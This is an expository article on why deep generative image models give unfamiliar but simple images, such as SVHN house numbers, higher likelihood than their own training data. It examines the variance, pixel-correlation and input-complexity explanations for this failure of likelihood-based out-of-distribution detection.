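# Why generative models give high likelihood to simple unfamiliar images: variance, input complexity and likelihood ratios

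## What image likelihoods were expected to show, and what they showed

A generative model is a neural network that learns the distribution behind a collection of examples. Many generative models of images can both produce new pictures and compute the likelihood of an existing one, a number for how probable the picture is under the learned distribution. Image classifiers and other networks tend to fail on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a distribution other than the training data's. A generative model of the training data should give such inputs low likelihood, so likelihood could serve as a safety check for detecting them. In 2018 several research groups found the opposite on some ordinary image collections, and researchers still disagree about why. Models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers, which were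 not in their training data, than to new photographs of animals and vehicles.

### Rejecting inputs of low density

Using a density model to catch unfamiliar inputs is an idea older than deep learning. Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, started from the industrial problem that it was hard to demonstrate that a trained network would keep giving reliable outputs in routine use. He identified novel inputs, which differ significantly from the training data, as an important source of errors, and tested a quantitative measure of novelty on a system for monitoring oil flow in pipelines. Later authors took from him the rule of fitting a density model $p(x)$ to the training inputs and refusing to make a prediction wherever $p(x)$ falls below some threshold. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) gives the current form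 of the rule, in which the threshold comes from in-distribution data alone. This is the method's main attraction, since nobody can collect examples in advance of everything that might turn up.

Fitting $p(x)$ to data is called density estimation. Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of the network until the average log-likelihood of the training examples, the mean of $\log p_\theta(x)$, is as high as possible. Write $p^*$ for the true distribution of the data. Then

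$$\mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p_\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p^*}[\log p_\theta(x)] - H(p^*)$$

The left-hand side is the KL divergence, the average extra code length from using $p_\theta$ instead of $p^*$ to encode the data. The last term, $H(p^*)$, is the entropy of the data, the average negative log-probability that $p^*$ assigns to its own samples. It is low for predictable data. Because entropy does not depend on $\theta$, raising the average log-likelihood is equivalent to reducing the KL divergence.

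A density must integrate to one, so raising it on the training images must lower it elsewhere. The threshold rule was based on the hope that "elsewhere" would include unfamiliar images. But the expectation in the formula is taken over $p^*$ only, so it includes no pictures of house numbers. The integral fixes the total probability but doesn't determine the density at any particular unfamiliar image.

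### Bits per dimension and AUROC

The standard unit for image likelihoods is bits per dimension, the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of pixel values $D$:

$$\text{bits per dimension} = -\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{D}$$

A lower score in bits per dimension means that the model gives the image a higher likelihood. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 dimensions, each an integer from 0 to 255, so a model that treated all 256 integers as equally probable would score exactly 8.

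Many models compute a density over continuous values, but image files hold integers. A continuous model could place an arbitrarily tall spike of density on each integer, and its likelihood would then grow without limit. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, explained the usual remedy, which is to add uniform random noise between 0 and 1 to every pixel value. They also showed that the average log-density of the noisy images is a lower bound on the average log-probability of the original integer images under a matching discrete model. The negative of that average log-probability is the number of bits that lossless compression based on the model would need, so bits per dimension can be read roughly as a file size.

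Researchers usually grade a detector by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes this curve as a plot of the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the chance that the detector scores a random OOD input as more suspicious than a random in-distribution one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value below 0.5 means the detector more often scores the in-distribution input as the more suspicious of the two.

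### Four families of model

A normalizing flow is an invertible function $f$ that maps an image to a vector of the same size, and training makes those vectors look like plain Gaussian noise. The density of an image then follows exactly from the change-of-variables formula:

$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log \left| \det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} \right|$$

Here $p_Z$ is the density of the noise, and the second term, the volume term, measures how much $f$ stretches space around $x$. If $f$ spreads a tiny neighbourhood of $x$ over a larger region of noise space, that neighbourhood gets more probability, so the density at $x$ is higher. Most image flows use coupling layers, which leave one half of the vector unchanged and use it to compute a scale and shift for the other half. This makes each layer easy to invert and the volume term a simple sum.

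An autoregressive model scans the picture row by row and predicts each pixel from those before it. Van den Oord, Kalchbrenner and Kavukcuoglu (2016), in *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks*, whose PixelCNN is the standard example, wrote the probability of an image as a product of these predictions:

$$p(x) = \prod_{i} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

The log-likelihood is the sum of the logs, and it is exact.

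Variational autoencoders (VAEs) generate an image by drawing a random code and passing it through a decoder network. The likelihood of an image is an integral over every code that could have produced it, which in practice nobody can compute exactly. VAEs typically supply only a lower bound. In *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models*, Wu, Burda and colleagues (2016) proposed using annealed importance sampling to estimate the likelihood itself.

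Diffusion models, the most recent of the four, learn to remove noise from images. Training adds varying amounts of Gaussian noise, which the network learns to predict. In their original form, these models too give only a bound on the likelihood. But as Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, a trained diffusion model also defines a deterministic path from image to noise, and applying a continuous version of the change-of-variables formula along that path gives the log-likelihood to high accuracy.

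Theis and his co-authors had already shown that good samples are poor evidence about a model's likelihood. Mixing a good density model with white noise, so that 99 samples in 100 are noise, lowers the log-likelihood of an image by at most $\log 100$. This is about 4.6 nats, or 6.6 bits, for the entire image, while different models of CIFAR-10 can differ by thousands of nats. Similarly, a mediocre density model can be made to produce near-perfect images with the same small loss in log-likelihood. The argument concerned only the training distribution, not unfamiliar inputs.

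### The 2018 result

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, put the threshold rule to the test. Their main model was Glow, a flow with coupling layers that Kingma and Dhariwal had published the same year. They trained one copy on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes such as dogs, horses, ships and trucks, and then computed the likelihood of images from SVHN, a set of house numbers cropped from Google Street View. A second copy trained on FashionMNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) and faced MNIST (handwritten digits). They also fed in pictures of a single constant value and pictures of random pixels. The average bits per dimension came out like this:

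| Input | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Glow trained on FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 3.386 | 2.902 |
| Test images from the same data set | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| Test images from the unfamiliar data set | 2.389 (SVHN) | 1.833 (MNIST) |
| Constant image | 0.589 (mid-grey) | 0.339 (black) |
| Random pixels | 15.773 | 8.686 |

The gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN is 1.075 bits per dimension, or about 3,300 bits over the 3,072 dimensions of an image. Each bit is a factor of two, so a typical house number has a density something like $2^{3300}$ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 test picture. A compressor built on this Glow would need roughly 1,330 bytes for an average CIFAR-10 picture, about 920 for a house number and under 230 for a plain grey square. Each image takes 3,072 bytes uncompressed.

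Overfitting cannot explain these numbers, because scores on CIFAR-10 training and test images differ by less than 0.08 bits per dimension, while SVHN images score about one bit better than both. A few outliers cannot explain them either, because the histograms show the whole SVHN distribution shifted towards higher likelihood. The Glow model was also not particularly weak. Nalisnick and colleagues had shrunk it to fit on a single graphics processor, but it still came close to the published original (3.46 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 against 3.35).

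### Facts that an explanation has to fit

The effect seen with Glow also appeared in RealNVP, an earlier flow, and in a PixelCNN and a VAE on both pairs of data sets. A PixelCNN has no noise space or volume term, and a VAE gives a bound on the likelihood rather than an exact value, so a detail of coupling layers can explain at most part of the evidence. Nalisnick and colleagues also cite concurrent work by Choi and Jang, who independently saw the same reversal from CIFAR-10 to SVHN with Glow.

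The failure also occurs with images other than house numbers. Below, "A to B" means that a model trained on data set A must detect data set B as OOD. Glow failed on CelebA (celebrity portraits) to SVHN. It also failed on pairs that start from ImageNet (a large and varied photograph collection), by a wide margin on ImageNet to SVHN and by a modest one on ImageNet to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

What happens on swapping the two data sets is, to my mind's eye of many later explanations, the most informative observation of all.

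A Glow trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 lower likelihood than SVHN, as the threshold rule requires, and a Glow trained on MNIST gives FashionMNIST lower likelihood than MNIST. SVHN therefore gets higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 whichever of the two the model was trained on. If the networks simply couldn't tell the two kinds of image apart, there should be errors in both directions. The SVHN-trained Glow gives SVHN test images 2.057 bits per dimension, and the CIFAR-10 model gives them 2.389, which is only a third of a bit worse.

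Constant images get the highest likelihoods of all. A uniform grey square gets 0.589 bits per dimension, although CIFAR-10 contains no such photograph. Random pixels, which are just as foreign to the training set, get 15.773, almost twice the 8 bits needed to store each raw value. The models can therefore flag some unfamiliar inputs very well, and they fail only on a certain kind.

Stopping training earlier would not have helped either. Nalisnick and colleagues plotted the bits per dimension of both data sets throughout training, and the curves never cross.

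They also trained five Glows from different random starting points and averaged the likelihoods, to reduce the effect of chance differences between training runs. The gap barely changed. On its own, this is a fairly weak test, because the average of five likelihoods is at least a fifth of the largest, so one model that assigns a very high likelihood is enough to keep the average high. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) provide better evidence in *The Signal in the Noise*. They trained five newer models and measured how much the log-likelihoods varied between models on each image. The spread was about the same for in-distribution and OOD images.

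One suspect inside the flow formula deserves a mention. When Nalisnick and colleagues split Glow's log-likelihood into its two terms, the noise term was slightly lower for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, as one would hope, and the volume term was a good deal higher. So they built a Glow whose volume term is the same for every input. SVHN still got the higher likelihood. (For this restricted model they could also derive an explanation from the variance of the pixels.)

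### A flaw in SVHN itself

A defect in SVHN affects many of these numbers. In *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models*, Xiao, Zenn and Bamler (2023) found that its official training and test splits do not appear to come from the same distribution. They used the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares two sets of images using features from a trained classifier and is lower when the sets are more similar. Two random subsets of the SVHN training split were 3.3 apart, while a training subset and a test subset were 16.7 apart. For CIFAR-10, both distances were 5.2. The test split looks like the easier part of the training distribution, and a diffusion model and a VAE trained on SVHN both gave the test images higher likelihood than their training images. Mixing the two splits and dividing them again removed the discrepancy, and Xiao and colleagues published the new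 splits as SVHN-Remix.

Most experiments that train on CIFAR-10 and test on SVHN use that easy test split, so the reported gap is probably somewhat too large, and the 2.057 above is probably too favorable. But the split can hardly be the cause of the effect, because the effect also appears in models trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST, and in models trained on ImageNet and tested on CIFAR-10.

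### Newer models

Density models have improved considerably since Glow (2018). Shen, Gan and Ling (2025), in *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start*, report 2.50 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, almost a full bit better than Glow. One might expect the reversal to have faded by now if crude modelling caused it.

Newer models still give SVHN images higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images. Ding and colleagues found this in 2025 with a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, computing likelihoods along the deterministic path. Bomatter and colleagues got the same result with flow matching, a recent way of training flows in which the network learns a velocity field that carries noise to images continuously. Their AUROC for CIFAR-10 to SVHN was 0.105, which means that, given one random image from each set, the house number has the lower likelihood only about one time in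 ten. Kim and Yoon reported an AUROC below 0.10 for older flows, so seven years of progress have made almost no difference on this pair.

The other pairs in the same experiments follow the 2018 pattern. The AUROC was 0.179 for a model trained on CelebA and tested against SVHN, and 0.980 for one trained on SVHN and tested against CIFAR-10. Reversing the rule to reject inputs with high likelihood would not solve the problem, because it would fix the first pair but ruin the second. For a model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against CelebA, the AUROC was 0.496, no better than chance, so the method can also fail without reversing the ranking.

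Li and colleagues tested whether better density models make better detectors. They trained RealNVP flows of several sizes on CelebA portraits, and the flows that gave portraits higher likelihood were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images. A Diffusion Transformer, a modern image generator, could also fail badly, but its score was the training loss, which is only a proxy for the likelihood.

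Bomatter and colleagues also ran their CIFAR-10 model on damaged copies of CIFAR-10 pictures. Added noise was easy to detect, with an AUROC of 1.00. But Gaussian blur gave 0.20 and altered contrast 0.19, so the blurred and contrast-altered pictures usually got higher likelihood than clean ones. In the combined CIFAR-10 and SVHN test sets, the pictures with the highest likelihood were simple CIFAR-10 images with constant backgrounds.

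## The variance explanation

Nalisnick and colleagues published an explanation together with their result. SVHN pixels vary less than CIFAR-10 pixels around roughly the same average, so house numbers fall nearer the centre of the model's density, where the density is highest. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, give a one-dimensional version. Suppose that a model has learned a standard Gaussian perfectly, and that the unfamiliar data come from a Gaussian with the same mean and a smaller standard deviation $\varepsilon$. Then

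$$\mathbb{E}[\log p(x)] = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log 2\pi - \begin{cases} 1/2 & \text{for the training distribution} \\ \varepsilon^2/2 & \text{for the unfamiliar one} \end{cases}$$

The unfamiliar data get the higher average whenever $\varepsilon$ is below 1. This happens even though nothing is wrong with the model, because the training data include the tails of the bell curve while the unfamiliar data stay in the middle.

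Most of the problems with the explanation arise because images have 3,072 dimensions instead of one. Variance here means the variance of one pixel value across all the images in a data set, not the contrast within a single picture.

### Expanding the log-likelihood around the mean image

Write $p^*$ for the distribution of the training images, $q$ for that of the unfamiliar images and $p$ for the trained model. The ranking is reversed on average when

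$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] > 0$$

Nobody can evaluate this by hand for a deep network, so Nalisnick and colleagues replaced $\log p$ with its second-order Taylor expansion around some point $x_0$:

$$\log p(x) \approx \log p(x_0) + g^\top (x - x_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x-x_0)^\top A\,(x-x_0)$$

The vector $g$ holds the first derivatives of the log-density at $x_0$. The matrix $A$ holds the second derivatives, which measure how sharply the log-density curves in each direction.

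The next step is to average this over $q$, average it over $p^*$, and subtract. The constant $\log p(x_0)$ cancels. The quadratic term can be rewritten using the identity $v^\top A v = \mathrm{Tr}(A\,vv^\top)$, where the trace $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. This leaves

$$g^\top\big(\mathbb{E}_q[x] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[x]\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big\{A\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\big\}$$

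where $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[(x-x_0)(x-x_0)^\top]$. If $x_0$ is the mean, $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the individual pixel values, and its other entries record how pairs of pixel values vary together.

Now assume that both data sets have the same mean, and put $x_0$ there. The term with $g$ vanishes:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big\{A\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\big\}$$

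Near a peak the log-density curves downwards, so $A$ is negative, and data with a smaller covariance get a higher likelihood. This is the Gaussian example in many dimensions.

Nalisnick and colleagues checked the equal-means assumption on the data. The SVHN means all fall within the range of the CIFAR-10 means, and the two sets of means differ by less than 38 in every dimension, on a scale from 0 to 255. This equality is fairly loose, since the standard deviation of CIFAR-10 pixel values is about 64 on the same scale.

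A bigger problem is that the expansion is accurate only close to $x_0$, which here is the mean image, a grey blur that looks like no photograph. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a typical CIFAR-10 picture is at a distance of about 14 from the mean image, and even a picture made only of pure black and pure white values would be at about 28. Nalisnick and colleagues call the approximation crude but defend it because it agrees with their observations.

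### Removing the volume term

For a flow, $A$ has two parts, one from the noise density and one from the volume term. Glow's volume term depends on the image because the scales in its coupling layers do. Nalisnick and colleagues made a constant-volume version by keeping the shifts and dropping the scales. A shift moves points without stretching the space between them, so the only stretching left comes from Glow's 1×1 convolutions, which multiply the channel values at every position by a fixed matrix $U_k$. The volume term is then a sum of terms $\log|\det U_k|$ that does not depend on $x$.

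SVHN still had the higher likelihood in this model, so the reversal does not require an image-dependent volume term. Such a term may still cause the reversal in an ordinary Glow, where it favors SVHN because of how the coupling networks predict pixels from their neighbours.

With the volume term gone, only the noise density contributes to the curvature. For Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, $\log p_Z(f(x))$ equals $-\|f(x)\|^2/2\sigma^2$ plus a constant, and differentiating twice gives

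$$A = -\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\Big[J^\top J + \sum_i f_i(x_0)\,\nabla^2 f_i(x_0)\Big]$$

where $J$ is the matrix of first derivatives of $f$ at $x_0$. Nalisnick and colleagues then simplified this heavily and arrived at

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] \approx -\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{c=1}^{3}\alpha_c^2\,\big(V_{q,c} - V_{p^*,c}\big)$$

Here $V_c$ is the variance of colour channel $c$, summed over the 1,024 positions in the image, and $\alpha_c$ is a number computed from the convolution weights. The three sums are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN, against 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. Putting them in gives

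$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\big(12.3\,\alpha_1^2 + 6.5\,\alpha_2^2 + 14.5\,\alpha_3^2\big) \ge 0$$

Squares cannot be negative, so SVHN gets the higher likelihood whatever the weights are. Nalisnick and colleagues concluded that the reversal would persist in any constant-volume Glow, and extended the conclusion to any noise density whose logarithm curves downwards, such as the logistic.

The formula gives only the sign of the likelihood gap, because the size depends on the weights. The simplest model with the right variances, a Gaussian that treats every pixel value as independent and matches CIFAR-10's channel variances, gives a rough idea of scale. It would favor SVHN by about 0.13 bits per dimension, compared with a gap of 1.075 in the ordinary Glow. The difference in variance alone therefore has an effect in the right direction, but a small one.

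### What the derivation drops

The claim that the weights do not matter is surprisingly strong, and it depends on the simplifications in an appendix to the paper.

The appendix treats the derivatives of the shift operations as ones, so that only the convolutions remain. That is correct for the half of the values that a layer shifts. But the layer computes the size of the shift from the other half, using a three-layer network with 400 hidden units in the CIFAR-10 models, so changing a value in that other half also changes the shifted values. The derivation omits these cross-derivatives, which contain most of what the flow has learned about how one pixel predicts another.

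It also sets the second derivatives of $f$ to zero. The shift networks are nonlinear, so in general they are not zero. Their contribution would vanish if $f$ sent the mean image exactly to the centre of the noise distribution, but nothing in the model forces it to. (Even $\alpha_c$ is a shortcut. The appendix multiplies together the row sums of the convolution matrices, where the chain rule calls for the product of the matrices themselves.)

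Finally, the appendix assumes that both covariance matrices are diagonal, meaning that no two pixel values are correlated. But neighbouring pixels in photographs are nearly always similar.

I think the last of these matters most. If the cross-derivatives were included, every pixel variance would still have a weight of the same sign, so the conclusion would hold as long as SVHN varied less at every position. It might not hold even then once correlations are included, because $\mathrm{Tr}(J^\top J\,\Sigma_q)$ also depends on which pixels vary together.

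The final formula also does not cover all the models that show this effect. As Nalisnick and colleagues point out, it does not apply to flows with scaling operations, and it was never meant for a PixelCNN or a VAE.

### Predictions that fit

Still, the explanation correctly predicts that the effect is one-way. Exchanging $q$ and $p^*$ flips the sign of the formula, so a model trained on SVHN should give CIFAR-10 the lower likelihood, and it does. Nalisnick and colleagues say that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and smaller variance.

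The pattern extends to ImageNet, whose means nearly overlap with those of the CIFAR data sets and SVHN. ImageNet has the highest variance of the group and SVHN clearly the lowest. This order matches the likelihoods from a Glow model trained on ImageNet, which are much higher for SVHN than for ImageNet and modestly higher for the CIFAR sets. If the sign of the likelihood difference does not depend on the model's weights, averaging several models or stopping training early should not help, and neither method helped when tested.

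Nalisnick and colleagues knew about the reversal before they derived the formula, so changing the images is a better test of the formula than explaining the reversal. They moved all the pixel values towards 128, the middle of the range, which makes the pictures greyer and reduces the data set's variance. The likelihood rose for both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, as predicted.

Greying an image changes more than its variance. Halving every pixel's distance from 128 cuts the variance to a quarter, but it also cuts the squared difference between any two neighbouring pixels to a quarter. The image becomes smoother and usually easier to compress, so other explanations predict the same result.

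The greying effect isn't universal either. *Robust outlier detection by de-biasing VAE likelihoods* (Chauhan, Mohan U and colleagues, 2021) varied the contrast of simulated images and found that the effect's direction in a VAE depends on the decoder's output distribution. A categorical decoder, which assigns a probability to each of the 256 pixel values, reconstructed high-contrast images worse and so gave them lower likelihoods, consistent with the greying effect. With a continuous Bernoulli decoder, whose density can rise steeply towards black or white, the effect was reversed. A VAE of this kind trained on CelebA gave its highest likelihoods to high-contrast faces on dark backgrounds.

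Their results for uniform images are even harder to reconcile with the variance explanation. Mid-grey images should get the highest likelihood because they are closest to the mean, but plain black and plain white images scored higher with both kinds of decoder. Chauhan and colleagues attribute this to the decoders, which can concentrate probability more tightly on extreme values than on intermediate ones. Under the continuous Bernoulli, even a perfect reconstruction of a grey image scores lower than a perfect reconstruction of a black or white one.

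### Equal variances, opposite likelihoods

A cleaner test would compare two sets of images that have the same mean and variance at every pixel but differ in some other way. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) built two such sets in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, though their purpose was to study compressed size as a measure of complexity.

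They drew all 3,072 values of each Noise image independently and uniformly from the full range. For each Constant image they drew just three values, one per colour channel, and repeated them across the whole picture, which gives a plain rectangle of some random colour.

In both the Constant and Noise data sets, each pixel's values are uniform between 0 and 1 across images. Their mean is 1/2 and their variance is 1/12, or about 0.083, compared with about 0.063 for CIFAR-10. In the units of the earlier formula, each channel sum is 85.3, while CIFAR-10's largest is 68.1. The variance explanation therefore predicts that Constant and Noise images get the same likelihood, and that both rank below CIFAR-10.

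Serrà and colleagues trained a Glow and a PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, on CIFAR-10:

| Images | Variance per pixel value | Bits per dimension, PixelCNN++ | AUROC, PixelCNN++ | AUROC, Glow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.083 | 0.25 | 0.006 | 0.024 |
| SVHN | 0.050 | 1.19 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| CIFAR-10 test | 0.063 | 2.21 | 0.506 | 0.564 |
| Noise | 0.083 | 8.22 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Of the twelve data sets tested, Constant had the highest likelihood and Noise the lowest. Their likelihoods differ by 8 bits per dimension even though their variances are identical. Constant also had a much higher likelihood than SVHN, although Constant's variance is about two-thirds higher.

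The two sets differ only in the correlations between pixels. Within one channel of a Constant image, all pixels have the same value, while in a Noise image the pixels are independent of each other. A formula that assumes diagonal covariances ignores these correlations, so it can't distinguish the two sets.

The grey square that Nalisnick and colleagues gave their Glow model was a much weaker test of the variance explanation than random colours, which contradict its prediction. The square is almost at the mean of CIFAR-10 and has no variance, so the explanation also predicts its high likelihood.

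A related experiment by Serrà and colleagues doesn't separate the effect of variance from that of complexity. They averaged Noise images over blocks of 2×2 pixels, then 4×4, and so on up to the full 32×32, and enlarged the results back to the original size. The likelihood rose steadily as the blocks grew, and they attributed this to falling complexity, arguing that only the block size had changed. But averaging independent values also reduces their variance, so the variance explanation predicts a rise too. With 2×2 blocks the variance drops from 0.083 to about 0.021, already far below CIFAR-10's, and with a single 32×32 block it is below 0.0001, so every image is almost exactly mid-grey.

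### Adding faint noise to house numbers

One could still object that plain rectangles and random pixels are artificial, and that there is no reason to expect a local approximation to hold for them. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, tested the explanation on SVHN itself. They confirmed that a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 gave SVHN the higher likelihood, then found that adding a little Gaussian noise to the SVHN images lowered their likelihood below CIFAR-10's.

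The noise raised the variance only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still below CIFAR-10's 0.06262. The order of the channel variances did not change either, so the formula still predicts higher likelihood for SVHN, which is now incorrect.

Lu and colleagues state a noise variance of 0.0064, but this figure is very likely the standard deviation. Independent noise adds its own variance to that of the data, so a noise variance of 0.0064 would have raised SVHN's variance from 0.05023 to about 0.0566. A standard deviation of 0.0064 means a variance of about 0.00004, which gives exactly the 0.05027 they report. Such noise amounts to about 1.6 grey levels out of 256, too little to see. The conclusion doesn't depend on this reading, since 0.0566 is also below CIFAR-10's variance, but the experiment is much more striking if the noise was invisible.

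A similar experiment by Kim and Yoon supports the smaller figure. They added Gaussian noise with standard deviations from 0.001 to 0.02 to SVHN images and scored them with Glows trained on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA. The detector failed as usual at the lowest noise levels, but the AUROC then climbed quickly and was close to 1 once the standard deviation passed about 0.01. Noise of that size adds 0.0001 to SVHN's variance, an increase of 0.2%. Even the strongest noise they used adds less than 1%.

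Lu and colleagues conclude that differences in variance cannot explain the anomaly, and that a second-order expansion around the mean is far too coarse for real data. I agree that differences in channel variance cannot explain it. But their experiment does not establish the conclusion about second-order expansions, because the formula that fails omits the correlations.

### The reply from correlated pixels

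A model with only two pixels shows how much the correlations can matter. Let it be a Gaussian with mean zero, a variance of 1 for each pixel and a correlation of 0.99 between them, as one might find for neighbours in a smooth photograph. Its log-density is a constant minus the penalty

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,x^\top \Sigma^{-1} x = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{s^2}{1.99} + \frac{d^2}{0.01}\right), \qquad s = \frac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \quad d = \frac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

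The direction $s$ is the shared brightness of the two pixels, which varies a lot under the model (variance 1.99). The direction $d$ is the difference between them, which barely varies (variance 0.01). The same amount of variation therefore lowers the log-density 199 times as much along $d$ as along $s$. The log-density is quadratic, so its second-order expansion is exact.

The table gives the expected penalty for several kinds of input. A lower total means a higher likelihood.

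| Input | Variance of each pixel | Penalty from $s$ | Penalty from $d$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own data | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Two equal pixels | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| The same, plus independent noise of variance 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| Two equal pixels with more variance | 1.30 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Two independent pixels | 1.30 | 0.33 | 65.00 | 65.33 |

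The pair of equal pixels stands in for SVHN, and it gets higher likelihood than the model's own data. Adding a little noise to the pair raises its penalty from 0.40 to 1.41 and reverses the ranking, even though each pixel still varies less than it does in the model's own data. This reproduces the result of Lu and colleagues on a small scale. The last two rows stand in for Constant and Noise images. Both have more variance per pixel than the training data, but Constant gets higher likelihood than the training data and Noise gets lower.

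The example also disproves the claim about arbitrary weights. A simple constant-volume flow represents this Gaussian exactly. It subtracts 0.99 times the first pixel from the second, then multiplies the result by about 7.1. The noisy pair has a smaller variance than the training data at both pixels, but this flow gives it a lower likelihood.

There is some evidence that real images behave in the same way. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, fitted a plain multivariate Gaussian, with its full covariance matrix, to the pixels of several data sets. They compared it with deep autoregressive models, a PixelCNN++ for CIFAR-10 and CelebA and a PixelSNAIL for TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. These are the AUROCs using the likelihood alone:

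| Data pair | Gaussian with full covariance | Deep autoregressive model |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to SVHN | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-10 to CelebA | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| CelebA to SVHN | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| CelebA to CIFAR-10 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| TinyImageNet to SVHN | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| TinyImageNet to CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

The Gaussian fails on the same four pairs as the deep models, and more severely. It has no coupling layers and its volume term is constant, so means, variances and correlations alone are enough to produce the reversal. Wang and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that the failures come from an undesirable property of deep models. They did not add faint noise to the images, so this half of the reply relies on the two-pixel example. I still expect such noise to strongly affect the likelihoods from a full-covariance Gaussian, because noise spreads its variance evenly over all directions,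 including those in which photographs hardly vary.

The reply preserves the second-order formula, but once the correlations are included, smaller variance no longer guarantees higher likelihood, and the formula's sign has to be worked out separately for each pair of data sets. The explanation also changes. SVHN images get high likelihood mainly because their neighbouring pixels have similar values, so the images vary mostly in directions in which CIFAR-10 images also vary a lot. Their smaller overall variance contributes only a little. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) took a different approach and reached a conclusion close to this one, that flows learn local correlations between pixels.

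A rough calculation suggests why such faint noise is enough. The ordinary Glow needed 2.389 bits per dimension for SVHN, which is the number of bits needed to encode a Gaussian variable with a standard deviation of about 1.3 grey levels. This can be read as the model's typical error in predicting a house-number pixel from the others. SVHN pixel values have a spread of about 57 grey levels, so noise of 1.6 grey levels is negligible compared with the spread but larger than the prediction error. If the predictions did not change, the noise would add about 1.2 bits per dimension, slightly more than the 1.075 by which SVHN was ahead. A real network would adjust its predictions when the neighbouring pixels are noisy, and its precision varies from pixel to pixel, so the estimate should be trusted only to an order of magnitude.

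## The input-complexity explanation

The correlations that the variance formula leaves out also determine how much an image can be compressed, and Serrà and colleagues based their explanation on compressed size. They argue that a model's likelihood mostly tracks how simple an input is, and that complexity is the "main culprit" behind the reversed rankings.

Complexity is a property of an image rather than of a pair of data sets, so the explanation correctly predicts that SVHN gets higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 whichever of the two the model was trained on. It also accounts for the effect of faint noise, which the variance formula could not explain. Storing that noise alone takes about 2.7 bits per value, more than Glow needed for a clean house number.

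### Kolmogorov complexity and compressed size

The standard formal measure of complexity is Kolmogorov complexity, which *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (Vitányi, 2020) defines as the length of a shortest program from which a fixed universal computer can reconstruct a file. A very short program can produce a grey square by printing one colour 1,024 times. Most images made of truly random pixels have no program much shorter than the list of pixels.

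No procedure can compute this number for every file. Running all the short programs to see which ones output the file doesn't work, because some never halt and no general test identifies them. Vitányi proves by contradiction that no such procedure exists. Suppose one could compute the complexity $C(x)$ of every string $x$. A program could then use it to search for the first string whose complexity is at least $m$. That program consists of a fixed text plus the number $m$, so its length is only about $\log_2 m$ bits plus a constant. For large $m$ this is less than $m$ bits, which is a contradiction because no program shorter than $m$ bits can output that string.

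One can still approximate $C(x)$ from above by running every program up to a certain length for $t$ steps and recording the length of the shortest one that produces the file. As $t$ grows, this length falls until it reaches $C(x)$, but no test can confirm that it has.

A lossless compressor gives an upper bound of the same kind, because the compressed file together with the decompressor is a program that reproduces the image. The complexity is therefore at most the compressed size plus a constant for the decompressor. Serrà and colleagues drop the constant and use

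$$L(x) = \frac{\text{size of the compressed image in bits}}{D}$$

which has the same unit as the model's score, bits per dimension. They tried three compressors: PNG, JPEG2000 and FLIF, the newest of them and nearly always the best.

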